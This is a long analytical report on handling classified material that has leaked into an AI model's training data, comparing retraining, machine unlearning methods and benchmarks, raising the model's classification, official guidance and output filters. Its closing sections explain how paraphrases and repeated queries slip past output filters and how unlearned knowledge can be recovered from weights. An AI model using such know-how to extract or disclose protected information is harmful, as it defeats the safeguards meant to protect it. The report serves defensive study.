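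A company may delete data, and the models trained on it, more than a decade after receiving the data. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. OkCupid settled with the FTC in March 2026, and Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted 3 million photos. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai also told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. The company did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long they had been in use.

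These cases show that a regulator can make a company give up a model because of its training data. They are weaker evidence that the models were destroyed, since the published accounts rely on the companies' own statements. An agency dealing with a classified spill would probably want someone to witness the destruction, as it would for a drive. The legal basis was also weak. Wilf-Townsend found in 2025 that no court had ruled on model deletion and no statute specifically provided for it.

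The FTC also has a different purpose, since its officials have defended deletion mainly as a way to stop companies profiting from data they obtained illegally. Wilf-Townsend objects that destroying a whole model can be grossly disproportionate when the unlawful data added little to its value, and wants courts to weigh the company's culpability, the hardship on each side and any milder remedy. The data's value matters less when the data is secret, because a classified report may add nothing useful to a model and still do serious damage if someone extracts it. But if the model retained nothing from the report, destroying the model protects nobody, and disproportionality is again a serious objection.

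The trade secrets dispute between Waymo and Uber over self-driving cars is a closer parallel in this respect, because the harm there was also a loss of secrecy. According to Bloomberg Government, the court found the harm irreparable because once Waymo's designs were mixed into Uber's engineering work, nobody could reliably separate them again. That case concerned a team of engineers, so it supports the general reasoning about contamination more than any claim about model weights.

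### A survey that looks for alternatives

Achille and colleagues, all affiliated with Amazon's cloud computing business, wrote their survey because they consider retraining impractical for most large models. They use "disgorgement", a legal term for giving up improper gains, to mean removing or reducing the effects of improperly used data. They compare five methods. A deterministic guarantee means that the data has not affected the model at all, and a probabilistic one means that its effect is statistically negligible.

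| Method | How it works | Guarantee | When the developer must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Discard the weights and train again without the data | Deterministic | After finding the problem |
| Unlearning | Adjust the existing weights | Probabilistic | After finding the problem |
| Compartmentalization | Train submodels on separate parts of the data, then drop or retrain the affected ones | Deterministic | Before training |
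| Differential privacy | Add noise during training to limit the effect of any small part of the data | Probabilistic | During training |
| Dataset emulation | Train on synthetic data that resembles the original without reproducing it | Deterministic | Before training |

If a developer discovers the report in an ordinary finished model, the only options are retraining and unlearning, and only retraining has a deterministic guarantee. Achille and colleagues write that developers of complex models have to measure the success of unlearning by experiment. Their survey was meant to find ways around retraining, but it supports the third premise of the argument, at least as of 2024. However, it recommends that developers choose a method according to its cost and its effect on the model's usefulness.

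Differential privacy comes with a precise guarantee, but repeated documents weaken it. Two numbers, ε and δ, set its strength, and smaller values mean more protection. Suppose someone tests whether a particular example was in the training data and accepts a false alarm rate of α. The test can then detect an example that really was there with a probability of at most

e^ε × α + δ.

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the limit is about 2.7 percent. If the report appears three times and each copy counts as one example, ε effectively triples and the limit rises to about 20 percent. With five copies, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so it sets no limit. Achille and colleagues warn about this problem with groups of related data. They add that nobody had tested the method on models with hundreds of billions of weights.

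Dataset emulation was even less ready for use. In one example, a program trained on synthetic images classified flowers correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for one trained on the real photographs.

Retraining also creates a compatibility problem, according to the survey. Two models trained on the same data can behave differently enough to disrupt software built around the first, so users have to test their systems again. Achille and colleagues argue that frequent retraining would make most large systems "essentially unusable". This objection is strong for privacy requests, which may arrive every day, but weaker for classified documents, which should be discovered less often. A developer that found several could remove them all in one retraining run.

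### Whether the cost is too high

Supporters of retraining can answer the cost objection by pointing out that defense organizations already destroy expensive equipment to protect information, including media that nobody knows how to sanitize. On this view, a contaminated model is another such medium, and its price doesn't justify a lower standard.

It is therefore not absurd to destroy something valuable because of one document, but the price still matters. Instruction 1001 takes replacement cost into account, and a $15 million training run costs far more than a drive. Destroying a drive is also tolerable partly because the owner can often restore the harmless files from a backup. The nearest equivalent for a model is a checkpoint from before the spill. If the contamination came during fine-tuning, the comparison is close because that checkpoint contains nearly everything of value. If it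 came early in pretraining, there is little to restore.

The benefit also depends on whether people can get the report elsewhere. In the worked example, three websites published it before the model existed. If the report is still online there, the developer would pay millions of dollars to destroy the model and gain little secrecy. The gain is even smaller if people have already downloaded the weights. The case for retraining is much stronger when an agency has fine-tuned a private model on a report that never left its own network. The model may then be the only way an uncleared person could get the text, and the agency can remove the report by repeating the fine-tuning without it, which cost perhaps $1,000 the first time.

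## The case for unlearning

A developer can cheaply repeat a short fine-tuning stage, but one that finds a Secret report in its pretraining data may have to spend $15 million or more to retrain the model. Supporters of unlearning would change the existing weights instead. Their best argument builds on NIST's definition of sanitization, which is based on the effort needed to recover the data. An information owner could specify who might try to extract the report and how. The developer would then adjust the weights until such attempts fail, and the model would have met the same sort of standard as a cleared drive.

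This argument holds even if some of the report remains in the weights, as long as the method makes recovery hard enough without ruining the model and the tests match the level of effort the owner chose. Unlearning is also faster. Retraining the model in the worked example would take weeks, while an unlearning run could finish on the day someone discovers the report. A developer might use unlearning to limit the damage even if it planned to retrain later.

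### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

The simplest method, gradient ascent, is training in reverse. It moves each weight with the slope of the loss instead of against it:

new weight = old weight + (learning rate × slope)

The model then assigns the passage a lower probability. This only roughly undoes the original training, because the gradients are computed from the finished model's weights, not the weights it had when it trained on the report.

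Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The loss, −ln *p*, has no upper limit, so the program can keep raising it after the passage has become very improbable. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show that in a simple classifier the steps stay about the same size even when the model no longer predicts the example at all. In their experiments, language models soon lost all general ability and produced gibberish, which the researchers call catastrophic collapse. A developer can try to stop in time, but the researchers found no pattern in when the collapse began.

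Gradient difference adds a counterweight. In the version that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested in *TOFU*, the developer minimizes

−(average loss on the forget set) + (average loss on the retain set)

Each step makes the report less probable and ordinary text more probable. The program draws one random retain example for every forget example, so the computation required depends on the length of the report, not on the 15 trillion tokens of training data. Maini and colleagues also tried keeping the model's predictions on retained text close to the original ones, and training it to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. An intelligence agency might dislike the second method, because answering "I don't know" on one narrow subject reveals that somebody removed something.

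### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a modified gradient ascent whose steps shrink as the passage becomes less probable. Let *p* be the probability that the model currently assigns to a passage, and *p*₀ the probability that the contaminated model assigned to it before unlearning began. NPO minimizes the average, over the forget set, of

(2/β) × ln(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

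The constant β, often 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its starting point. As *p* approaches zero, the expression also approaches zero and can go no lower. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with making the process more stable. In practice, each NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by a factor *W*:

*W* = 2*p*^β / (*p*^β + *p*₀^β)

Suppose the Secret report contains the sentence "The northern radar station is offline for maintenance from 0200 to 0500 on the first Tuesday of every month." The developer wants the model to stop completing this sentence when prompted with "The northern radar station". If the rest of the sentence is 20 tokens long and the contaminated model gives each token a probability of 60 percent, the probability of the whole continuation, *p*₀, is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000.

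At the first step *p* equals *p*₀, so *W* is 1. Take a weight of 0.031198 at which the loss on this sentence has a slope of 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the update is

0.031198 + (0.0001 × 1 × 0.02) = 0.031200

The program changes the other weights in the same step, each according to its own slope, then recalculates *p* and repeats. The table shows how the update shrinks with β at 0.1. Every row uses a slope of 0.02 so that the rows are comparable, although the real slope would change.

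| Typical probability per token | *p*/*p*₀ | *W* | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00000200 |
| 30% | About 1 in a million | 0.40 | 0.00000080 |
| 15% | About 1 in a trillion | 0.12 | 0.00000024 |
| 6% | 1 in 10^20 | 0.02 | 0.00000004 |

Gradient ascent would add 0.000002 in every row. For a simple model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

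NPO's smaller steps have a drawback. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that NPO removed the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent. NPO also does not aim for the probability that a model trained without the report would assign. Such a model might still give these tokens a typical probability of 20 percent, because phrases like "of every month" are easy to guess. If NPO lowers the figure to 6 percent, the sentence becomes less likely than it would be in that model. NPO also lowers the probability of all 20 tokens, although only the times and the day are secret.

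### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next. RMU picks one layer and trains the model so that text from the forget set produces meaningless activations there. The later layers then have nothing useful to work with. The developer minimizes

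‖*h* − *c***u**‖² on forget tokens + α × ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² on retain tokens

Here *h* is the current list of activations for a token, and *h*₀ is the list the original model produced. The vector **u** is a fixed random direction, *c* sets how far along **u** the activations should go, and α sets how strongly the retain set counts. The double bars mean the distance between two lists.

RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. An early version of the paper describes the method under the name CUT. Where RMU uses a random direction, CUT calculates one by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" a subject from those for "You are a novice at" it. CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, where guessing would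 score 25. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. A larger model, Yi-34B, dropped from 76.3 to 30.9 percent on biology and lost about four points on general knowledge.

Those are good results, but the experiment tested removing a field of knowledge, and RMU may remove too much when the target is a single report. It worked better when the retain set was general Wikipedia text than when it was harmless text on related subjects, because the model could relearn the removed knowledge from related text. A developer that used RMU on the radar report might therefore damage the model's legitimate knowledge of radar.

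Recent variants try to target the disruption better or make it last. Adaptive RMU, which *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses as a baseline, adjusts *c* to the size of the activations it displaces. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes earlier versions for disturbing all features of the activations alike, and proposes a selective method. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids the directions in which activations vary most, because changes along them are easy to reverse, and disrupts the activations along the remaining directions.

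### Resetting neurons

*Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) proposes a cruder method called SANI. The developer lists the words to remove and resets a random half of the neurons, or units, in the model's last layer. This is meant to disrupt fine detail while preserving the general language ability of the earlier layers. The developer then repairs the model by retraining it on the original data, but never trains it to predict a listed word.

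In one test, Boutet and Magnana treated 380 names and other terms from a collection of books as confidential and used unlearning to remove them from BERT, an older language model with 110 million weights. Before unlearning, the model predicted these terms about 470,000 times. This fell to 60,000 after one epoch (a full pass through the data) and 30,000 after two. The model could still identify emotions in tweets as well as before.

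The drop came mostly from terms that appeared often in the training data. For very rare terms, the number of predictions rose slightly, probably because removing the common ones left the model fewer words to choose from. The Secret report appears only three times in 15 trillion tokens, so this exception may be more relevant to it than the average result. Boutet and Magnana also treat 20 percent of the original training cost as the upper limit for unlearning. That is very little for a hospital's fine-tuned model, but it would be about $3 million for the model in the worked example.

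### Certified removal and its limits

A different line of research comes with a mathematical guarantee. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that nobody can distinguish a model after removal from one that never used the data. Formally, let *T* be any set of possible models. An unlearning procedure achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every training set, every example in it and every *T*,

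P(unlearned model is in *T*) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in *T*) + δ

P(retrained model is in *T*) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in *T*) + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training and removal. If ε and δ are both zero, each possible model is equally likely under both procedures, which is exact unlearning. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5 percent more likely under one procedure than under the other. This form of guarantee comes from differential privacy, but the developer applies it when removing the data rather than during training.

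Guo and colleagues achieve it for simple models with a Newton update, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope:

new weights = old weights − *H*⁻¹*g*

Here *g* is the slope of the loss on the remaining data, and *H*, the Hessian, is a table showing how the slope for each weight changes when any weight changes. Suppose a model with a single weight has to predict the numbers 4, 5 and 9 with one value, and its loss is half the sum of the squared distances to them. Training settles on the average, 6. To remove the 9, the developer calculates the slope on the other two numbers, (6 − 4) + (6 − 5) = 3, and the curvature, 2. The update moves the weight by −3/2 to 4.5, the average of 4 and 5. Influence functions use the same calculation to estimate how much one example affected the weights.

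In more complicated models, the update that removes data leaves a small error, which might reveal something about that data. Certified methods hide this error with random noise, and *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) describes one that retrains the model if the possible error exceeds a set limit.

None of this carries over to a large language model. Guo and colleagues' proof covers linear models with a convex loss, which has a single lowest point that training can reach. A language model's loss has many low points, and developers stop training before reaching one, so a single step from the current weights cannot show where a different training run would have ended. The Hessian is also far too large. It has an entry for every pair of weights, or 4.9 × 10^21 entries for a model with 70 billion weights, and would take as much storage as 70 billion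 copies of the model. Zhang and colleagues call it intractable for language models. *SOUL* (2024) uses rough estimates of the curvature to improve unlearning in language models, but these estimates do not provide the guarantee.

### What the methods achieve on TOFU and MUSE

Without a guarantee, the case for unlearning depends on tests. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is one of the two benchmarks, or standard tests, that shaped the field, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) still calls it the de facto testbed. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from this data.

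TOFU scores the result in two ways. Model utility combines nine measures of the model's remaining knowledge of the other invented authors, real authors and the world. Forget quality comes from a statistical test that compares the model with one that never trained on the removed authors. For each question, the test uses the probabilities that each model assigns to wrong answers relative to the right one. A forget quality above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference between the models. When only two authors are removed, the test has just 40 questions, so a pass may just mean that the sample was too small to detect a difference.

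Gradient ascent, gradient difference and the other two methods that Maini and colleagues tried all did badly. On Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, forget quality never rose above 0.01 when they removed 1 percent of the authors. With larger forget sets, the models that forgot well became unusable. Zhang and colleagues later found that when they removed 10 percent of the authors, NPO combined with training on the retain set was the only method to pass the 0.05 threshold while keeping most of the model's utility. With some tuning, it passed even when they removed 90 percent.

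In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) set a harder test with real text. They fine-tuned one model on BBC news articles and another on the Harry Potter books, applied eight unlearning methods, and compared the resulting models with ones that had never trained on the forget set. The table gives some of their scores for news, which measure word overlap with the correct text or answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

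| Model | Repeats removed articles | Answers questions on removed articles | Answers questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
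| NPO with predictions on the retain set held steady | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |

The retrained model does not score zero on the removed articles, because it can guess some words and facts. A good unlearning method should match the retrained model's scores, and none does. NPO alone destroyed the model as thoroughly as gradient ascent, so its smaller steps are not enough without a retain set. With a retain set, NPO almost stopped the model from repeating the articles but left most of its knowledge of their contents. This is a serious failure for a classified report, because an adversary does not need the exact wording to learn when the radar is offline.

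Most methods also left the removed articles with a loss that was clearly too low or too high, so an outsider could tell that they had been in the training data. Performance got worse as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and again when Lee and colleagues removed several sets one after another. Size is much less of a problem for the Secret report, whose three copies total only 60,000 tokens, but an agency that cleaned the same model after every spill would eventually see performance decline from the repeated removals.

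### A test with secret chip designs

The published experiment closest to a spill is in *SALAD* (2025). Wang, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on public examples of chip design code and 703 secret designs from their own laboratories. They then tried six methods of removing the secret designs, and trained a clean model on the public examples alone for comparison. The table shows how much of each secret design the models reproduced, and a membership inference score, which estimates whether the designs were in the training data.

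| Model | Overlap with the secret designs | Membership score |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 45.1% | 89.1% |
| Clean | 37.9% | 74.6% |
| Gradient difference, three epochs | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gradient ascent, three epochs | 1.7% | 59.0% |
| RMU, three epochs | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| NPO, three epochs | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| NPO, one epoch | 36.2% | 29.7% |

Chip code follows strict conventions, so even the clean model reproduced more than a third of designs it had never trained on. Wang and colleagues favor gradient difference for protecting in-house designs because it brought both the overlap and membership scores close to zero. Those scores are far below the clean model's, and they acknowledge that such aggressive methods also damage useful abilities. Stopping NPO after one epoch brought overlap closest to the clean model's, but the membership score was still much too low.

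A related experiment measured the damage from unlearning by removing a public set of chip design problems and testing the models on a different set. With up to 15 attempts per problem, the clean model scored 83. After three epochs of unlearning, RMU scored 75, NPO 57, gradient difference 21 and gradient ascent 1. RMU's result is the best evidence here that a developer can remove specific technical material and still have a useful model. But the experiment used a small model and material added by fine-tuning, and repeating the fine-tuning without that material would also have taken little compute.

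Unlearning's clearest advantage is its low cost. In tests by Lee and colleagues, one step on 65,536 tokens took between 4 and 9 seconds on eight older Nvidia chips. All three copies of the Secret report would fit into a single step. For the model in the worked example, ten passes over them with NPO, plus an equal amount of retained text, would take about 7 × 10^17 operations. That is roughly half an hour on one H100, or less than $2 at $3.39 an hour. Retraining from scratch would take about nine million times as much computation. A real unlearning job would need many chips at once to hold the model, and staff and testing would cost far more than the computation, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the $15 million for retraining.

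The latest attempt to approximate retraining, *Learning to Unlearn* by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), trains a small neural network to predict the weights that retraining would produce. For small models, the results were about as accurate as retrained models. But the network needs many examples of models before and after retraining, and these would be too expensive to produce for a model with 70 billion weights.

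### Untraining one report or unlearning a subject

Some of the disagreement about results comes from the word "unlearning." Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers use it for two different goals. Untraining undoes the effect of training on particular examples, called the forget set, and its target is a model trained only on the rest of the data. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, treats the forget set as a sample of some larger body of knowledge or behavior and removes all of it. Its target is a model trained without any examples of that knowledge or behavior, including those the developer did not list.

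Untraining and unlearning can have very different results. Suppose the developer untrains the Secret report, but dozens of news articles in the training data mention the radar station's maintenance hours. A model trained without the report would have learned the hours from the articles, so a perfectly untrained model still gives them. If the model did not memorize the report, perfect untraining changes nothing. Triantafillou and colleagues measure memorization as the probability that a model trained with an example predicts it correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. If the first probability is 70 percent and the second is 5 percent, the score is 0.65, and untraining should remove only that difference.

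A spill mainly calls for untraining, because the aim is to return the model to its state before it was trained on the report. The developer should not have to remove everything the model knows about radar, but the forget set must include every summary, excerpt and translation of the report, which are just as secret. If the developer finds all of them and the information appears nowhere else in the data, untraining and unlearning have the same goal. If the developer misses some, it needs a method that generalizes beyond the examples it found. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted data in which untraining methods failed badly when researchers had identified only part of the corruption. When the secret comes from combining unclassified items, there is no report to untrain, and only unlearning in the narrower sense could help.

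This also affects the choice of method. NPO targets particular passages, and Triantafillou and colleagues describe research in which models treated with it stopped producing the target text but still paraphrased it. RMU is designed for whole subjects, so it might prevent the paraphrases but also remove legitimate knowledge. None of the experiments above shows a method that removes one document's information in every wording and leaves the rest of the subject intact.

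### Removing data or suppressing outputs

Cooper and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They argue that removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs are different goals, and that achieving one does not ensure the other. After a developer removes the report from a model, the model might still infer the maintenance hours from other sources, or repeat them when a user supplies them in a prompt. Conversely, a model that never mentions the hours may still hold them in its weights.

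The benchmarks do not show which of the two a method has achieved. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 on the smallest TOFU task, among the best results on that test. Its method trains a second model to remember the forget set and subtracts that model's predictions from those of the original. The original weights do not change, so anyone who obtained them could leave out the subtraction.

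Supporters of unlearning can accept the distinction and reply that sanitization has never required removal. For example, NIST counts cryptographic erase as purging, although the encrypted data stays on the drive. The information owner cares whether an adversary can obtain the report. If a change to the weights makes that infeasible, it should not matter whether the information is gone or only inaccessible. A change to the weights also stays with the model when it is copied, whereas a thief could switch off a separate output filter.

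The reply succeeds as a point about definitions. But cryptographers can estimate how much work it would take to read an encrypted drive without its key, and nobody can yet make such an estimate for an unlearned model. In some cases, a little further training has brought the lost knowledge back. Thorough questioning of the model might satisfy an owner who is worried only about users of a hosted chatbot, but neither TOFU nor MUSE tests whether someone could recover the report by examining or retraining the weights.

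## The case for keeping the model and raising its classification

Nobody can yet show that unlearning has removed a secret report from a model, and retraining may cost millions of dollars. An organization can instead leave the weights unchanged, mark the contaminated model Secret, move it to a network approved for Secret information and let only cleared people query it. Instruction 1001 already allows this remedy for other contaminated media.

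Secrecy rules are meant to keep information from unauthorized people, not to destroy it. Cleared staff can still read the original report in a Secret filing system, and a model that has memorized parts of it need not do any more harm on the same network. Raising the model's classification to Secret protects whatever it memorized, so nobody has to find the report in the weights or prove that it is gone. If the model memorized nothing, the organization has lost only some convenience.

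Relabeling is also much cheaper than retraining. At $3.39 per GPU-hour, running the model in the worked example on eight H100s for a year would cost about $240,000, while retraining would cost roughly $15 million. Capacity approved for Secret work would probably cost more, but its price would have to be about 60 times higher to match the cost of retraining.

Finally, relabeling is reversible. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012), a manual last amended in January 2025, requires a decision, whenever someone creates a classified document, on how long the information must stay secret. A radar station's maintenance hours may no longer matter once the schedule changes. If the information owner then declassifies the report, the organization can return the model to general use without changing the weights. If several reports contaminated the model, it would have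 to keep its higher classification until all of them were declassified.

### Whether a model takes on the classification of its data

Everforth ECS, a contractor, says that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". The official rules are less direct because they were written for documents. The main one, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, defines information as any knowledge that can be communicated, whatever its physical form, as long as the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. Under this definition, weights are not exempt just because they are numbers.

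The most relevant rules concern derivative classification, which covers new material based on information that is already classified. Under the Department of Defense manual, anyone who incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it in a new form, must mark the result as classified. Federal regulations contain nearly the same rule for contractors. Photocopying and other mechanical reproduction do not count as derivative classification, but a copy of a Secret page is still Secret.

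The classifier must choose the marking by analyzing what information the new material "contains or reveals". A model that retained nothing from the report would therefore not be Secret merely because a developer trained it on the report. The manual also forbids classifiers to rely on "general rules" about broad classes of information, so a slogan such as Everforth's is not enough. Classifiers need a classification guide, a marked source or a ruling from an original classification authority, an official empowered to make the initial decision to classify information.

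In practice, nobody can establish that a model retained nothing. When sources of guidance conflict, the manual requires staff to protect the material at the highest level that any source specifies until an authority resolves the conflict. An agency unsure what a model contains would probably do the same. The training data would determine the model's initial classification, and the agency could lower it later if tests gave the authority enough confidence.

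Writers mark a classified document portion by portion, so a reader can take an unclassified paragraph out of a Secret report and use it freely. Nobody can mark a model's weights this way, so training on one 80-kilobyte classified report raises the classification of the entire 140-gigabyte file.

A model may need a higher classification than anything in its training data. Under the executive order, a compilation of unclassified items can be classified if together they reveal a connection that meets the order's standards and that no single item reveals. A blog post from Canisius University argues that a language model will learn more patterns across its sources than a person could, and that nobody can guarantee those patterns don't warrant a higher classification than the sources. The concern is reasonable, but the post offers no measurements, and a model that learned a pattern during training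 may not be able to state it accurately when asked.

The government's power to classify such patterns is also limited. Under the Defense Department manual, it generally cannot classify the results of a contractor's independent research if the contractor had no access to related classified information. It can do so if it acquires a proprietary interest in the results or the contractor asks for classification. If a commercial model derived a secret entirely from unclassified sources, and the rule applied to its developer, officials might be unable to raise the model's classification without the developer's cooperation.

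A leaked report is a simpler case. It stays classified under the manual, so a model that memorized it remains classified even if, as in the worked example, anyone can read the report on three websites. However, the original classification authority may declassify leaked information, and that might be the most sensible remedy for a report that is already public.

### What official guidance on AI covers

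The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees how federal agencies handle classified information. In Notice 2026-01, dated March 30, ISOO (2026) prohibits agency personnel from entering classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such information. It also prohibits entering controlled unclassified information into these systems unless the environment meets the standards for protecting it. ISOO advises agencies to consult their information officers and classification staff before deciding what a system may receive.

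The notice distinguishes three types of system. An open system may change as it takes in new information, including from its users. A closed system stays the same until a developer or administrator changes it. A one-way system takes in outside information but does not use or share its users' input outside their session or another set boundary.

These categories help an agency judge whether a prompt could end up in a model's weights, but they don't cover models already trained on classified information. A closed system could run on such a model and still fit ISOO's definition, and the notice gives no instructions for handling one.

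The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) comes closer. Its main text never mentions spillage or unlearning, but several of its recommendations bear on a contaminated model:

- **Origins of the data.** Records of where training data came from should help determine the security category of the resulting system.
- **Review of outputs.** Teams should examine what a system produces, at least whenever it comes up for reauthorization, and consider whether it belongs at a different impact level. Impact levels rate the harm from a security failure and are separate from classification levels.
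- **Aggregation.** Security plans should consider the risk that combined data is more sensitive than its parts.
- **Disposal.** When an organization retires a system, it must account for the model's weights as well as its data and test results, and follow the NSA's rules for destroying storage devices.

The instruction on disposal is the clearest official sign that the department believes weights can hold sensitive material. The guide justifies the instruction by citing the "large aggregation of data" in AI systems and the danger that an adversary could obtain it. The guide discusses retraining only as a way to keep a model accurate as conditions change, and tells organizations to define in advance when to retrain.

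The guide's list of security controls for developing AI systems includes incident handling and incident monitoring but omits IR-9, the federal control for responding to spills. Other rules may still require organizations to apply IR-9, and the guide is advice that they can adapt. But a security officer who relied on that list alone would find no procedure for handling a Secret report in the training data.

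NIST is developing more specific advice in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An overlay selects and adapts controls from NIST's general catalogue for a particular kind of system. NIST replaced "AI" in the project's name on October 20, 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans overlays for five uses, including language model assistants, AI agents and AI development. The only draft overlay on the project page is an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The page lists model weights among the components to protect but does not mention spillage, sanitization, unlearning or retraining. The finished overlays could still cover them, since the catalogue they draw on includes IR-9.

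### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

The Pentagon has considered putting secrets into model weights on purpose. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that officials were discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder, models had been allowed to read classified data but not learn from it. The training data for the new versions might include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The department planned to test how well models performed with unclassified data before moving to classified data.

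According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the Pentagon would train copies of AI models in a secure data center approved for classified projects. It would remain the sole owner of the data, and company employees would see the data only in rare cases and with the right clearance. This plan applies the containment approach from the start, because the trained copy would stay in a classified environment while the original would remain unclassified.

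As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed that this training has begun. In May the department signed agreements to deploy commercial models on its classified networks. DefenseScoop (2026) counts eight companies, while *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) counts seven. In September, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Deploying a model to read classified files does not put them into its weights. The military version of ChatGPT, which handles CUI, keeps users' data in its own environment and does not train on it, according to Fortune (2026).

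Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that such a model could reveal classified information to military staff who are not cleared for it. Secure buildings and networks do little to reduce this risk, because these people already have access to them. For example, two employees with Secret clearances may query the same model even though only one has a need to know about a particular operation.

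Suppose an agency trains a model on reports from three restricted programs with 400, 300 and 250 authorized readers, and only 40 people are authorized for all three. If the agency enforces need-to-know strictly, only those 40 may use the model. If it admits everyone with the right clearance level, a user could obtain information from a program they are not authorized to access. Each additional program makes the model more informative but reduces the number of people who can properly use it, unless the agency keeps each program's data in a separate adapter.

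Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". He now runs a company that prepares files for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial interest in agencies using retrieval instead. His objection is still sound, and it also applies to models contaminated by accident. Raising a model's classification to Secret keeps out people without clearances, but it does not enforce need-to-know among those who have them.

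### Access limits, logs, filters and withdrawal

Restricting access is the most important tool for an organization that keeps a contaminated model. Administrators can confine the weights to approved machines, require users to identify themselves and approve each group of users separately. They also have to control copying. The Defense Department guide recommends storing models in a secure catalogue where staff can find them and fine-tune them for new tasks, but doing this with a contaminated model could spread the classified data to the models derived from it.

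Logs record who asked what and how the model answered. They can deter misuse and help the information owner assess the damage from a leak. But they reveal a leak only after it has happened, and any log that contains text from the report must also be treated as Secret. Cleared staff must read the logs, and they need to know enough about the report to recognize a fragment of it.

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. The Department of Defense lists output filtering as a priority for both AI models and the infrastructure that hosts them. The simplest version looks for exact matches. A 20,000-token report contains 19,951 overlapping runs of 50 tokens, and a program can compute a short fingerprint of each run and block any answer that contains a match. This check is fast and reliably stops the model from reproducing whole pages.

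A fact can be much shorter than a page. The sentence about the radar station in the worked example has about 25 tokens, so a filter that looks for runs of 50 could let it through word for word. Checking for shorter runs would catch it, but would also block innocent answers that contain phrases such as "on the first Tuesday of every month". Even then, the filter would miss a paraphrase like this:

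"Servicing shuts the northern radar down between two and five in the morning, once a month, on the first Tuesday."

This discloses everything that matters, yet it shares at most four consecutive words with the original. One of Lee and colleagues' unlearned models could still answer many questions about BBC articles that it had almost stopped repeating. They did not test filters, but a filter for long matching passages would not have blocked such short answers.

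Developers can also instruct a model not to discuss a subject. The Mack Institute, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, cautions that such instructions can fail because a model's answers are probabilistic. It adds that a model trained on classified information may use that information in its answers "regardless of whether it recites the information directly".

A more capable filter uses a second model to compare the meaning of each answer with that of the report. This should catch many paraphrases, but it will also make mistakes, and users can try repeatedly. If a filter catches 99 percent of disclosures and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 disclosures gets through is about 63 percent. For 500 disclosures, it is more than 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a filter that performs well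 on single answers may not stop a persistent user. Logging queries and limiting their number can help.

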